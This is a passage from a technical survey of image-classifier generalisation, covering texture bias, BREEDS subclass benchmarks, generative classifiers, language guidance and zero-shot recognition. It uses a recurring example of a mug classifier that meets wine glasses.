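Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training pictures were partly responsible. A network modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, so ImageNet gives a network little reason to learn overall shapes. The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which broke the link between texture and label. The patch network's top-five accuracy fell to 10.0% when it was trained and tested on these pictures. After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of its decisions on the conflicting pictures, up from 22% when trained on the originals.

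The architecture was the same, so the training pictures had changed the rule. The retrained network was also more robust to almost every kind of image distortion except blurring. On ordinary pictures, its top-five accuracy was lower, at 82.6% against 92.9% for normal training. Training on both sets of pictures and then again on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 93.3%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the test using pictures with conflicting shape and texture was unfair to both networks and people. The borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and it often included bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

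Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well.

| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture weakened | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
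|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 relied most on local shape, such as the curve of a mug's handle or a piece of its rim. Without that cue, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy as the basic one. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture.

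These measurements have weaknesses too. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce a cue without removing it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Some modern training methods also include distortions that resemble the shuffled pictures, which could inflate the results.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original pictures in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, and their results suggest the same conclusion as those of Burgert and colleagues. Convolutional networks could hardly recognise the objects in the pictures. When the networks could choose from all of their labels, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. A ratio hides this weakness, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

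Kim and colleagues made new pictures that each showed a clear shape or a clear texture. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the old ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means using only texture. Among 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, those that made better use of both shape and texture tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

The original experiment still shows that when older networks recognised anything in a conflicting picture, it was usually the texture. Later evidence suggests that they mostly didn't need texture to recognise ordinary objects, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise. None of these tests involved new classes. A wine glass differs from a ceramic mug in both material and local shape, so a network trained on mugs could fail on it whichever side of the dispute is right.

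### More variety with the same number of pictures

In experiments published in 2022, researchers also tested whether a more varied training set helps when it is no larger. They trained networks to name both an object and the direction it was viewed from. One dataset contained photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, giving 36 combinations. The researchers held out six combinations, chosen so that every kind of vehicle and every direction still appeared in training. They varied how many of the other combinations the training set covered, while keeping the number of images fixed.

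Covering more combinations meant fewer images of each, and accuracy fell somewhat on the training combinations but rose substantially on the held-out ones. The same happened with realistic computer-generated pictures of five car models, and with handwritten digits that varied in position or size. A developer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy would therefore have picked a training set that generalised worse to new combinations.

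The researchers traced the improvement to what the networks' individual units responded to. With more combinations in training, more units responded strongly to one kind of object seen from any direction, or to one direction whatever the object. Using a separate network for each question increased this specialisation. The separate networks did much better than one shared network on the held-out combinations, but slightly worse on familiar ones. Doubling the shared network's width made little difference, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having more units.

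In the mug example, this suggests replacing some of the mugs with beakers and teacups instead of photographing more mugs. If every beaker is glass and every teacup is ceramic with a handle, the rule "has a handle or is made of glass" still fits, so the set should include a ceramic beaker, which has no handle. The plates and bowls need the same variety. If the makers photograph vessels in many rooms but leave all the plates and bowls on the original dining table, the rule "is not on that dining table" will separate the two groups perfectly.

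Using many kitchens should also make the backgrounds harder to memorise, much as a larger bank of patterns delayed the use of watermarks in Marty and colleagues' experiment.

The toy-vehicle results apply most directly to cases like a glass mug with a handle, when the network has seen glass and handles separately. They apply less directly to a wine glass because it has a stem, which mugs, beakers and teacups don't have. A network trained on those vessels can learn that handles and ceramic are optional, but not that a broad base is optional, because all of them have one.

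### Training the network to model the whole picture

Another option is to change what training rewards. An ordinary classifier learns *p*(label | picture), the probability of each label given the picture, so it can stop learning once it finds any cue that separates the labels. A generative classifier learns *p*(picture | label), how probable the whole picture is for a given label, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate *p*(label | picture).

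For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. During training, the model receives a picture with random noise added, along with the picture's label, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new picture, they added noise to it and ran the model once with each possible label. They repeated this with different noise and chose the label that gave the lowest average error. For text, they put a marker for each possible label before the passage and chose the label that made the passage most probable.

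A model may be able to label a bird from the background alone, but it can't reconstruct the bird's picture that way, so training keeps pushing it to learn about the bird. Li and colleagues compared the two methods with ordinary training and three existing remedies for shortcuts. They trained every model from scratch, so that none had an advantage from earlier training.

| Accuracy on the difficult cases | Ordinary training | Best existing remedy | Generative classifier |
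|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tumours at an unseen hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Land use in later satellite images, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

For birds, portraits and comments, the figures are for whichever group the model handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. The generative classifier scored higher than ordinary training on all five tasks, though only barely on portraits. It also scored higher on the familiar test data for three of the five, but on comments its accuracy on familiar data was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training.

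Li and colleagues checked their explanation in several ways. During training on the comments, examples that fitted the shortcut soon had little effect on the ordinary classifier but kept updating the generative one. Size doesn't seem to explain the generative classifiers' advantage. The image generators were much larger than the ordinary networks, but making the ordinary networks larger didn't help. On the comments, between models of exactly the same size and design, the generative one scored 61.4% on the worst group and the ordinary one 35.7%. Training the ordinary model to predict the text as well, without giving it the label first, left its score at 35.4%. The model therefore had to learn how the whole input depended on the label, not just learn about the whole input.

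In a simpler experiment with artificial data, each example had one dependable cue, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand irrelevant numbers. A basic generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while a basic ordinary classifier needed thousands to do the same. But when the researchers quadrupled the random variation in the dependable cue, the ordinary classifier did better on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers seem to favour the cues that vary least within a class, which are not always the intended ones.

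This preference wouldn't solve the mug problem by itself. All the mugs are on the counter, so the counter is as consistent a cue as anything about the mugs themselves. The tests also used only familiar labels. A picture of a wine glass might be very improbable both under a model of "drinking vessel" learned from mugs and under a model of "not a drinking vessel" learned from plates and bowls. The answer would then depend on which poor fit happened to be slightly better. The method also has to run the model for every label, and Li and colleagues say that classifying images this way currently takes too much computation to be practical.

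### Guidance from a language model

An ordinary label doesn't indicate that a mug is more like a teacup than a plate. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to supply this information from language models already trained on text. They kept the models' weights fixed and compared two ways of using the models.

In explicit guidance, a language model converts a description of each class into a list of numbers. During training, the researchers calculate how similar each pair of pictures is according to the vision network, and how similar the descriptions of their classes are according to the language model. They add a penalty for the difference:

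total error = classification error + λ · (1/*N*²) · ‖*S*<sub>vision</sub> − *S*<sub>language</sub>‖².

*S*<sub>vision</sub> and *S*<sub>language</sub> are the two tables of similarities for a batch of *N* pictures, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the descriptions of mugs and teacups are similar, the penalty pushes the network to represent their pictures similarly. In implicit guidance, the researchers insert part of the language model between the vision network and the final classifier, so everything the classifier receives passes through it. This method uses no descriptions or penalty.

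In one test, a network had to classify portraits as male or female after training on data in which most blonde people were women and most non-blonde people were men. The paper's main text describes blonde men and non-blonde women as unseen in training, while its appendix calls them "rare or unseen". Either way, the test used new or rare combinations of familiar features, and both labels were familiar.

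| Accuracy | No guidance | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Non-blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

With implicit guidance, the network's accuracy on non-blonde women rose from 27.7% to 53.8%, a relative gain that the paper reports as a 94% improvement. The network still misclassified nearly half of these women, and it misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land.

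It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from language. On the portraits, explicit guidance raised overall accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%. Replacing the language model's learned numbers with random ones still gave 67.3%, preserving more than half of that gain, and assigning descriptions to the wrong classes gave 68.9%. For implicit guidance, randomly rearranging the language model's learned numbers gave 70.9%, compared with 75.9% when they were left intact.

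Gowda and colleagues conclude that the gains from explicit guidance come from the meaning of the descriptions. Their results on ordinary photographs support this better than their results on portraits do. On a standard ten-class dataset, random or mismatched guidance gave lower accuracy than no guidance. The portrait task has only two classes, so the penalty uses one number from the language model, the similarity between the two descriptions, which can't contain much information about what distinguishes men from women.

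Language guidance might be more useful for vessels, because the makers could describe many kinds. But with explicit guidance, a description of a goblet has an effect only if some training pictures are labelled "goblet", because the penalty compares the classes of the pictures in the batch. Recognising goblets from their description alone requires a different method.

### Which of these changes help with new classes?

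Most of these experiments tested networks on known classes in new conditions. Repainting textures helped networks recognise familiar objects in distorted pictures. Generative classifiers helped with misleading backgrounds and with data from a hospital not seen in training. Language guidance helped with unusual combinations of sex and hair colour, and more varied training data helped with new combinations of known objects and viewpoints.

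Gowda and colleagues ran one test with wholly new classes, using ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that belong to none of the standard ImageNet classes. Explicit guidance raised the score from 41.7 to 46.7, while implicit guidance raised it only to 42.2. The test is closer to flagging a wine glass as unknown than to recognising it as a drinking vessel. BREEDS is more relevant to recognition, because it tested whether several kinds of robustness training help networks recognise new subclasses.

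Developers who want a mug classifier to accept stemware have good reasons to try training on more varied vessels, and perhaps to try a generative classifier if they have the resources for one. They would have to measure how much either helps with wine glasses.

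## Do image classifiers recognise new kinds of a thing they know?

Image classifiers trained from scratch recognise new subclasses far more often than chance, but much less reliably than the subclasses they were trained on. The clearest evidence comes from BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks from 2020. On one of them, a network had to choose among 30 labels for each picture. It chose correctly for 89% of pictures of subclasses it was trained on and 51% of pictures of new ones.

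### Building the test from existing labels

If the makers of the vessel classifier tested it on wine-glass photographs from a different website, a drop in accuracy might be due to differences in lighting or cameras. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, reduced this problem by taking both the training and test pictures from ImageNet, which already has narrow labels such as "goblet" and "coffee mug". They grouped these classes into superclasses and randomly split the classes in each superclass into two halves. They used pictures from one half to train networks to name the superclass, then tested the networks on pictures from the other half.

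ImageNet's class hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and is poorly suited to images. It groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", and its "dog" branch is 25 times the size of its "cat" branch. Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand so that the members of each superclass shared visible features and superclasses at the same level were about equally broad. They removed groupings based on function without a common appearance. "Drinking vessel" is based largely on function, so it may be harder than most classes in BREEDS.

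| Task | Superclasses | Examples | Subclasses of each for training | Subclasses of each for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | Mammal, furniture | 10 | 10 |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | Fruit, tableware | 4 | 4 |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | Ape, bear | 2 | 2 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 26 | Fence, ball | 2 | 2 |

The "tableware" superclass in ENTITY-30 resembles the mug problem. Its training half consists of mixing bowls, water jugs, beer glasses and water bottles, and its test half consists of goblets, wine bottles, coffee mugs and plates. A network can't rely only on hollowness, because plates are tableware too. "Kitchen utensil" is a separate superclass whose training half includes measuring cups and coffeepots. A network that calls a coffee mug a kitchen utensil is therefore marked wrong, though the mistake is partly due to how the benchmark separates the two superclasses.

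The test half of "footwear" includes knee pads, and the test half of "timepiece" in NON-LIVING-26 includes parking meters, so a few of the errors on BREEDS are probably reasonable answers. But such odd entries can't explain most of the drop, because it is also large on LIVING-17, where the classes are tidy groups such as turtles and bears.

### Can people do it?

A random split might leave nothing visible connecting the training half of a superclass to its test half, which would make the task impossible. To check, Santurkar and colleagues gave online workers a version with two superclasses at a time. Each worker saw two unnamed groups of 20 training pictures, one for each superclass, and then sorted 12 new pictures into the groups. The new pictures showed unfamiliar subclasses in the main condition and the same subclasses as the training pictures in a control condition.

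People did only slightly worse on the unfamiliar subclasses, and on ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They would have scored about 50% if the pictures had given no clue to the grouping, so their success shows the task can be done.

The researchers then restricted their best network, DenseNet-121, to the same two options. It did better than people on familiar subclasses but worse on unfamiliar ones, so unclear pictures alone don't explain the networks' difficulty.

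Withholding the names was meant to make people rely on the pictures alone, but they could still use what they already knew. A worker who had used goblets before could group one with beer glasses and water jugs because they are all for drinks. The experiment therefore shows that the pictures are enough for somebody with ordinary knowledge of the world, but not that a learner with only the training pictures could work out the grouping. Sorting pictures into two random groups is also easier than choosing among 30 labels, so the comparison with people needed a two-option version of the network's task.

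### How far accuracy fell

Across the networks and tasks, accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. The figures for ResNet-50 are typical.

| Task | Familiar subclasses | Unfamiliar subclasses | Relative accuracy | Unfamiliar subclasses after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 68% | 79.3% |
| ENTITY-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 57% | 77.6% |
| LIVING-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 63% | 86.0% |
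| NON-LIVING-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 47% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would score between 3% and 8%, so the networks learned a good deal that carries over to new subclasses. But an ordinary test on familiar subclasses would have given almost the same score for all four tasks, and would not have shown that the network would misclassify most of the unfamiliar man-made objects in NON-LIVING-26. Accuracy on familiar subclasses was also fairly similar across superclasses, while the drop on unfamiliar ones varied widely.

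Relative accuracy is accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses divided by accuracy on familiar ones. Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare training methods that also change accuracy on familiar subclasses. Networks that were more accurate on familiar subclasses tended to have higher relative accuracy too. The ratio can mislead on its own. A network that scores 60% on familiar subclasses and 45% on unfamiliar ones has a relative accuracy of 75%. A network that scores 90% and 60% has a lower relative accuracy, 67%, although it is more accurate on both.

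For the last column of the table, the researchers retrained only the network's final layer, which combines the network's internal measurements into a score for each label. They used labelled pictures of the unfamiliar subclasses, and this recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. The network therefore already had much of the information needed to classify a goblet, but its final layer had not learned to use it for goblets. Networks trained entirely on those subclasses did better still, so the original network also lacked some useful measurements.

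Retraining identifies the cause of the failure, but it doesn't show that a network can generalise to unseen subclasses, because the network has now trained on labelled examples of them. The researchers also chose the learning rate for retraining by its test accuracy, which makes the recovery look slightly better than it otherwise would.

High accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses wouldn't prove that a network had learned the intended rule either. The "vessel" class in ENTITY-30 covers ships, and its test half includes catamarans and ocean liners. Most were presumably photographed at sea, like the ships in the training half. A network could classify many of them correctly by recognising the water, and BREEDS has no pictures chosen to test for this.

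### Training methods meant to make networks robust

Santurkar and colleagues tried four ways of making networks less sensitive to superficial changes. They added random noise to the training pictures, blanked out random blocks, or repainted the pictures as Geirhos and colleagues had done. The fourth, adversarial training, alters each picture slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the altered picture correctly.

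None of the four methods raised relative accuracy by more than a few percentage points. On ENTITY-13, mild adversarial training took ResNet-50's relative accuracy from 68% to 70%. Its accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses rose by only half a point, to 63.0%, while its accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.5% to 89.9%. Adversarial training helped more when combined with retraining the last layer. On NON-LIVING-26, the retrained network reached 78.8%, compared with 76.6% after ordinary training.

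Training on repainted images made a smaller network, ResNet-18, worse at recognising unfamiliar subclasses. On LIVING-17, its accuracy on them fell from 58.2% to 44.0%, and its relative accuracy fell from 63% to 55%. Repainting makes networks more robust to distortion, but that doesn't guarantee success with new subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be a useful cue in these tasks. That seems plausible for snakes, since an unfamiliar snake still has scales, but less so for vessels, which can be glass, clay or metal. Part of the loss may come from training on paintings and testing on photographs.

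### Easier and harder splits

How far accuracy falls depends on which subclasses are in the training half and which are in the test half. The "mammal" class in ENTITY-13 has dogs in both halves, so a network tested on pugs was trained on elkhounds and wolfhounds. An armadillo in the test half has no such close relative in the training half.

Santurkar and colleagues varied this deliberately. In easier splits, they put closely related subclasses on both sides. In harder ones, they kept whole branches of the hierarchy together, so the test subclasses were only distantly related to the training ones. In the mug example, an easy split might train on beer glasses and test on wine glasses, while a hard one might train only on bowls and plates and test on all kinds of glasses. Accuracy on familiar subclasses was about the same for all the splits, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones was much lower for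 the harder splits. After the last layer was retrained, scores were again similar across the splits.

A single figure for "accuracy on unseen classes" therefore means little without some account of how close those classes are to the training data. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, proposed a way to measure the distance. They use a formula for the similarity of two concepts in WordNet:

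similarity(*a*, *b*) = 2 · *I*(*s*) / (*I*(*a*) + *I*(*b*)).

Here *s* is the narrowest category that contains both concepts, and *I*(*c*) = −log *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that fall under *c*, so narrower categories have a higher *I*. Suppose there are 20,000 concepts, and "goblet" and "coffee mug" each count as one. Their similarity is about 0.6 if the narrowest category containing both is "drinking vessel", with 50 concepts, and about 0.3 if it is "container", with 1,000.

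Sariyildiz and colleagues built ImageNet-CoG by ranking about 5,000 concepts by their similarity to the nearest of ImageNet's thousand standard classes, then dividing them into five sets of increasing distance. This grades difficulty much more finely than BREEDS does. But testing on ImageNet-CoG involves training a new classifier on labelled pictures of the unseen concepts, so the scores are comparable to the retrained scores in BREEDS and don't measure whether a model can recognise the concepts without that training. The similarity ranking also relies on word meanings, which Santurkar and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to appearance.

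### Newer networks have much the same problem

The networks in the BREEDS study are old, and better designs might have closed the gap. To test this, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five networks from scratch, including two newer designs, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, without any pictures of the held-out subclasses. Su and colleagues also recorded each network's confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer. These are the results on NON-LIVING-26.

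| Network | Accuracy on familiar subclasses | Accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses | Average confidence on unfamiliar subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 75.7% | 39.8% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 46.5% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 71.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.2% | 30.3% | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 80.9% | 42.9% | 76.6% |

The newer designs did no better than ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 did worst, but it was also the weakest on familiar subclasses, and vision transformers usually need more data than this task provides.

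All five networks were far too confident. ConvNeXt-T's average confidence was 77%, but it was right only 43% of the time. To compare this with the effect of poor picture quality, Su and colleagues blurred and otherwise degraded pictures of familiar subclasses until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on unfamiliar ones. On average across four datasets, its confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the degraded pictures, but only 9.9 points on the unfamiliar subclasses. The network could therefore be more confident when it misclassifies a clear photograph of an unfamiliar subclass, such as a wine glass, than when it misclassifies a blurred photograph of a familiar one, such as a mug.

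Changing how a classifier is trained seems to help more than using a newer design. Li and colleagues trained their generative classifiers on LIVING-17 and ENTITY-30 and compared them with the published BREEDS results. At the same accuracy on familiar subclasses, the generative classifiers were more accurate on unfamiliar ones, especially on ENTITY-30. This is the most direct evidence that generative classifiers could help with wine glasses. It also suggests that an unfamiliar subclass, though a poor fit to every label, often fits the right one best.

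Li and colleagues trained their classifiers from scratch, but the classifiers worked on pictures compressed by a previously trained network. On three other tasks, the researchers replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted only to the training pictures. Accuracy on the difficult cases rose on at least one task but fell from 79.4% to 61.7% on birds with misleading backgrounds, so the network's earlier training may matter in some cases.

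### Training on more kinds of each thing

Su and colleagues also built a larger test with 25 superclasses, some of which had far more training subclasses than others. ResNet-50's accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%.

| Superclass | Subclasses in training | Accuracy on familiar subclasses | Accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
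| Utensil | 5 | 80.7% | 34.7% |
| Musical instrument | 15 | 90.3% | 73.0% |
| Clothing | 33 | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |

The table can't show that variety causes the improvement, because dogs may resemble one another more than utensils do. "Cat" was also a separate superclass from "big cat", and confusion between the two might account for many of the errors on "big cat".

Su and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled version of the experiment, in which they kept the number of training pictures per superclass fixed and changed only how many subclasses the pictures covered. Accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses was 26.1% with one subclass, 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. Overconfidence also fell. The advice to replace some of the mugs with beakers and teacups therefore holds for new subclasses as well as for new combinations of familiar features.

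Most of the gain came from the second and third subclasses, and each figure comes from a single training run, so it is hard to say how much adding more subclasses would help. Results on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, suggest that it can help a lot. The networks learned to name 25 broad biological groups in that collection from an average of 137 species each. Their accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 percentage points on species absent from training, compared with 29 to 40 on the other datasets.

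### When the model can also name the subclass

BREEDS networks can only answer with a superclass. A classifier in a product might instead have labels at both levels, such as "drinking vessel" and "coffee mug". The best answer for a wine glass would then be the broader label. *Arbor* (2026) tested this by holding out one narrow class from each superclass that had at least three.

The paper's proposed method, also called Arbor, never answered with the superclass when it had trained only on narrow labels. It assigned between 38% and 74% of the pictures to a specific class, which was necessarily wrong. This happened because every narrow label in training lowered the score of the broader label above it, so the model learned to avoid broad answers. A rival method that represents superclasses separately gave the right superclass for 73% of unseen kinds in a collection of bird photographs. However,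 the held-out birds may not have been entirely new to it, because the collection has only about 5,400 training pictures and researchers usually start from a pretrained network when they have so few.

### Results from pretrained models

Many recent BREEDS scores come from models that had probably already been trained on the "unseen" subclasses. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested a range of pretrained vision models on all four BREEDS tasks. They left each model unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, on the usual training half of the subclasses. Some of the models had been pretrained on ImageNet, which is also the source of BREEDS's held-out subclasses.

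Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted the models to judge similarity more as people do. They fitted a large model to people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, used it to generate many more judgements about ImageNet pictures, and trained the other models to reproduce those judgements. Before this training, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

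The adjustment improved BREEDS accuracy for every type of model. If a model represents goblets as similar to mugs, a boundary drawn around mugs is more likely to include goblets. Increasing model size without the adjustment didn't help. Among three models trained to classify images, the largest was the worst on all four tasks before the adjustment and the best after it.

After learning the similarity judgements, even a network with no pretraining did about as well as the pretrained ones on ENTITY-13 and ENTITY-30. But the judgements were about ImageNet pictures, probably including the held-out subclasses, so this network had most likely learned something about goblets too. Although the results are good evidence that human-like similarity helps a classifier extend a label, they are weak evidence about subclasses that are new to the model.

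Su and colleagues ran a small check that avoids this overlap. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's thousand standard classes and tested it on subclasses from outside that thousand. Its accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar subclasses was 28.0 percentage points, compared with 30.3 for the network trained from scratch, so pretraining did little to close the gap. The pretrained network's confidence fell somewhat more on the unfamiliar subclasses than the other network's did, which made it less overconfident. The check covers only one network and one fairly small pretraining dataset, so it can't rule out a larger benefit from pretraining on billions of pictures.

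## Do a class's name and description let a model recognise it unseen?

Unlike the networks in the BREEDS study, a model doing zero-shot recognition is given some information about the new classes, such as their names or lists of their features. This can work well. On one standard animal benchmark, a recent method correctly named 75% of pictures from classes absent from training, even when it could also choose from the classes it was trained on. But the information helps only if the model can detect the features described, or if earlier training has connected the class's name to something visible.

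### Recognising a goblet from its attributes

The older approach describes each class by its attributes, which are visible properties that several classes can share. Suppose the makers of the vessel classifier have no pictures of goblets. They describe a goblet as having a stem and a bowl, being transparent, and having no handle. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared many methods that use such descriptions. One of the simplest, Direct Attribute Prediction, has three steps:

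1. Train a separate detector for each attribute on labelled pictures of the seen classes. Mugs can teach the handle detector, glass mixing bowls the bowl and transparency detectors, and candlesticks the stem detector.
2. Run every detector on the new picture to get a probability for each attribute.
3. Compare these probabilities with each class's description, and choose the class that fits best.

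The score for a class *c* is the product, over all attributes *m*, of

*p*(*a*<sub>*m*,*c*</sub> | picture) / *p*(*a*<sub>*m*,*c*</sub>).

Here *a*<sub>*m*,*c*</sub> is the value that the description of class *c* gives for attribute *m*, such as "no handle". The top of the fraction is the probability that the picture has that value, and the bottom is how common the value is among the training classes, so matching a rare value counts for more.

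Suppose the detectors give a photograph of a glass goblet a probability of 0.9 for a stem, 0.8 for a bowl, 0.7 for transparency and 0.1 for a handle. If every value is equally common in training, the denominator doesn't affect the ranking. Goblet scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45, where the last 0.9 is the probability of no handle. A glass jug, with a bowl and a handle but no stem, scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.006. The classifier picks "goblet" without having trained on any goblets.

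The result depends heavily on the description. If the transparency detector gives a silver goblet 0.05, its score for "goblet" falls to 0.03, while its score for "egg cup", described as an opaque bowl on a stem, is 0.62. The detectors may also have learned shortcuts. If every candlestick in training held a lit candle, the stem detector might respond to flames. Using attributes therefore moves the mug problem from the class to its parts, where it may be easier to solve because many different classes can supply examples of a stem.

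Many later methods don't use separate detectors. They learn a single function that scores how well a picture matches a whole description:

*F*(picture, class) = θ(picture)ᵀ · *W* · φ(class).

θ turns the picture into a list of numbers, φ does the same for the class description, and *W* is a table of weights learned from the seen classes. Training adjusts *W* so that each picture matches its own class's description better than the others. At test time, the makers add the description of a goblet to the list and leave *W* as it is.

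### When familiar classes are also options

In the original version of the task, the model chooses only among unseen classes. In real use, a vessel classifier would also be given pictures of classes it was trained on, such as mugs, with nothing to mark them as familiar. In generalised zero-shot learning, the model therefore chooses among both seen and unseen classes for every picture.

Adding the familiar classes to the possible answers can ruin a method that had seemed to work. Xian and colleagues tested Direct Attribute Prediction on 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes, and held ten kinds out of training. When the model could choose only among those ten, its accuracy was 46.1%. When the same model could choose among all 50, its accuracy on the held-out kinds fell to 0.0%, although it was still 84.7% on the familiar kinds.

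To summarise performance on both groups, researchers use the harmonic mean:

*H* = 2 · *S* · *U* / (*S* + *U*),

where *S* is accuracy on seen classes and *U* is accuracy on unseen ones. A model that scores 80% on seen classes and 20% on unseen ones has a harmonic mean of 2 × 80 × 20 / 100, or 32%. The ordinary average would be 50%, the same as for a model that scores 50% on both. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a model can't earn a good score by ignoring the new classes. But a model that scores 20% on seen classes and 80% on unseen ones also gets 32%, so the two accuracies still need reporting separately.

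| Method, tested on the animal photographs | Unseen classes, with only unseen options | Unseen classes, with all options | Seen classes, with all options | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Attribute Prediction | 46.1% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 0.0% |
| ALE | 62.5% | 14.0% | 81.8% | 23.9% |
| DeViSE | 59.7% | 17.1% | 74.7% | 27.8% |
| ZeroDiff with extra attributes (2025) | 88.0% | 75.1% | 89.4% | 81.6% |

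ALE and DeViSE are matching methods of the kind described above. Both did far better than Direct Attribute Prediction on unseen classes, but still mislabelled most pictures from those classes.

The cause is a bias towards seen classes. The right answer during training is always a seen class, so the model learns to score those classes highly. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a common correction, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every seen class. If a goblet photograph scores 0.60 for "mug" and 0.55 for "goblet", subtracting 0.10 from "mug" gives the right answer. Subtracting too much would make the model label real mugs as goblets. Xian and colleagues insist that researchers tune such settings on a separate set of held-out classes, because tuning them on the test classes would defeat the purpose of the test.

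The last row of the table shows the field's progress with ZeroDiff, a generative method. ZeroDiff learns from seen classes to produce the internal measurements that a picture of a described class would give, then produces imitations for the unseen classes. An ordinary classifier trains on both the real and imitation measurements, which makes it less biased towards the seen classes. Ye, Gowda and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts*. They started from an image network trained on ImageNet's thousand standard classes, which include none of the ten test animals.

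Ye and colleagues also had a language model write extra attributes, since having experts write them is expensive. Even when asked for visual features, it produced some that no photograph could show, such as "cunning behavior". Some visible features were useless too, because "furry" fits too many animals to tell them apart, and a feature found in only one class can't help a model apply what it learned from the seen classes to the unseen ones. The researchers therefore kept attributes that several classes shared but most lacked. For example, "has a stem" would be a good attribute for vessels if the training classes included candlesticks.

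These extra attributes account for little of the progress. They raised ZeroDiff's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.0% when only unseen classes were options. In a simpler matching method, the selected attributes raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.0%, and a new component that links attributes to parts of the picture raised it to 76.6%.

Fifty animals with expert descriptions are also an easy case. When Xian and colleagues tried to recognise about 20,000 further ImageNet classes, they had no attributes, so they represented each class by numbers a program had learned for its name from Wikipedia text. The best method was right less than 1% of the time, which is far above chance with so many classes but useless in practice. Names became much more useful once models could learn them from captioned pictures.

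### How CLIP uses a name

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both kinds of embedding have the same length, so a program can measure how similar a picture is to a piece of text. CLIP trains on large batches of captioned pictures. In each batch, the training algorithm makes each picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions.

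To classify a photograph, a user writes the possible class names into short phrases, such as "a photo of a goblet". It is common to use several phrases for each class and combine them:

*w*<sub>goblet</sub> = (average of the phrases' embeddings) / (length of that average).

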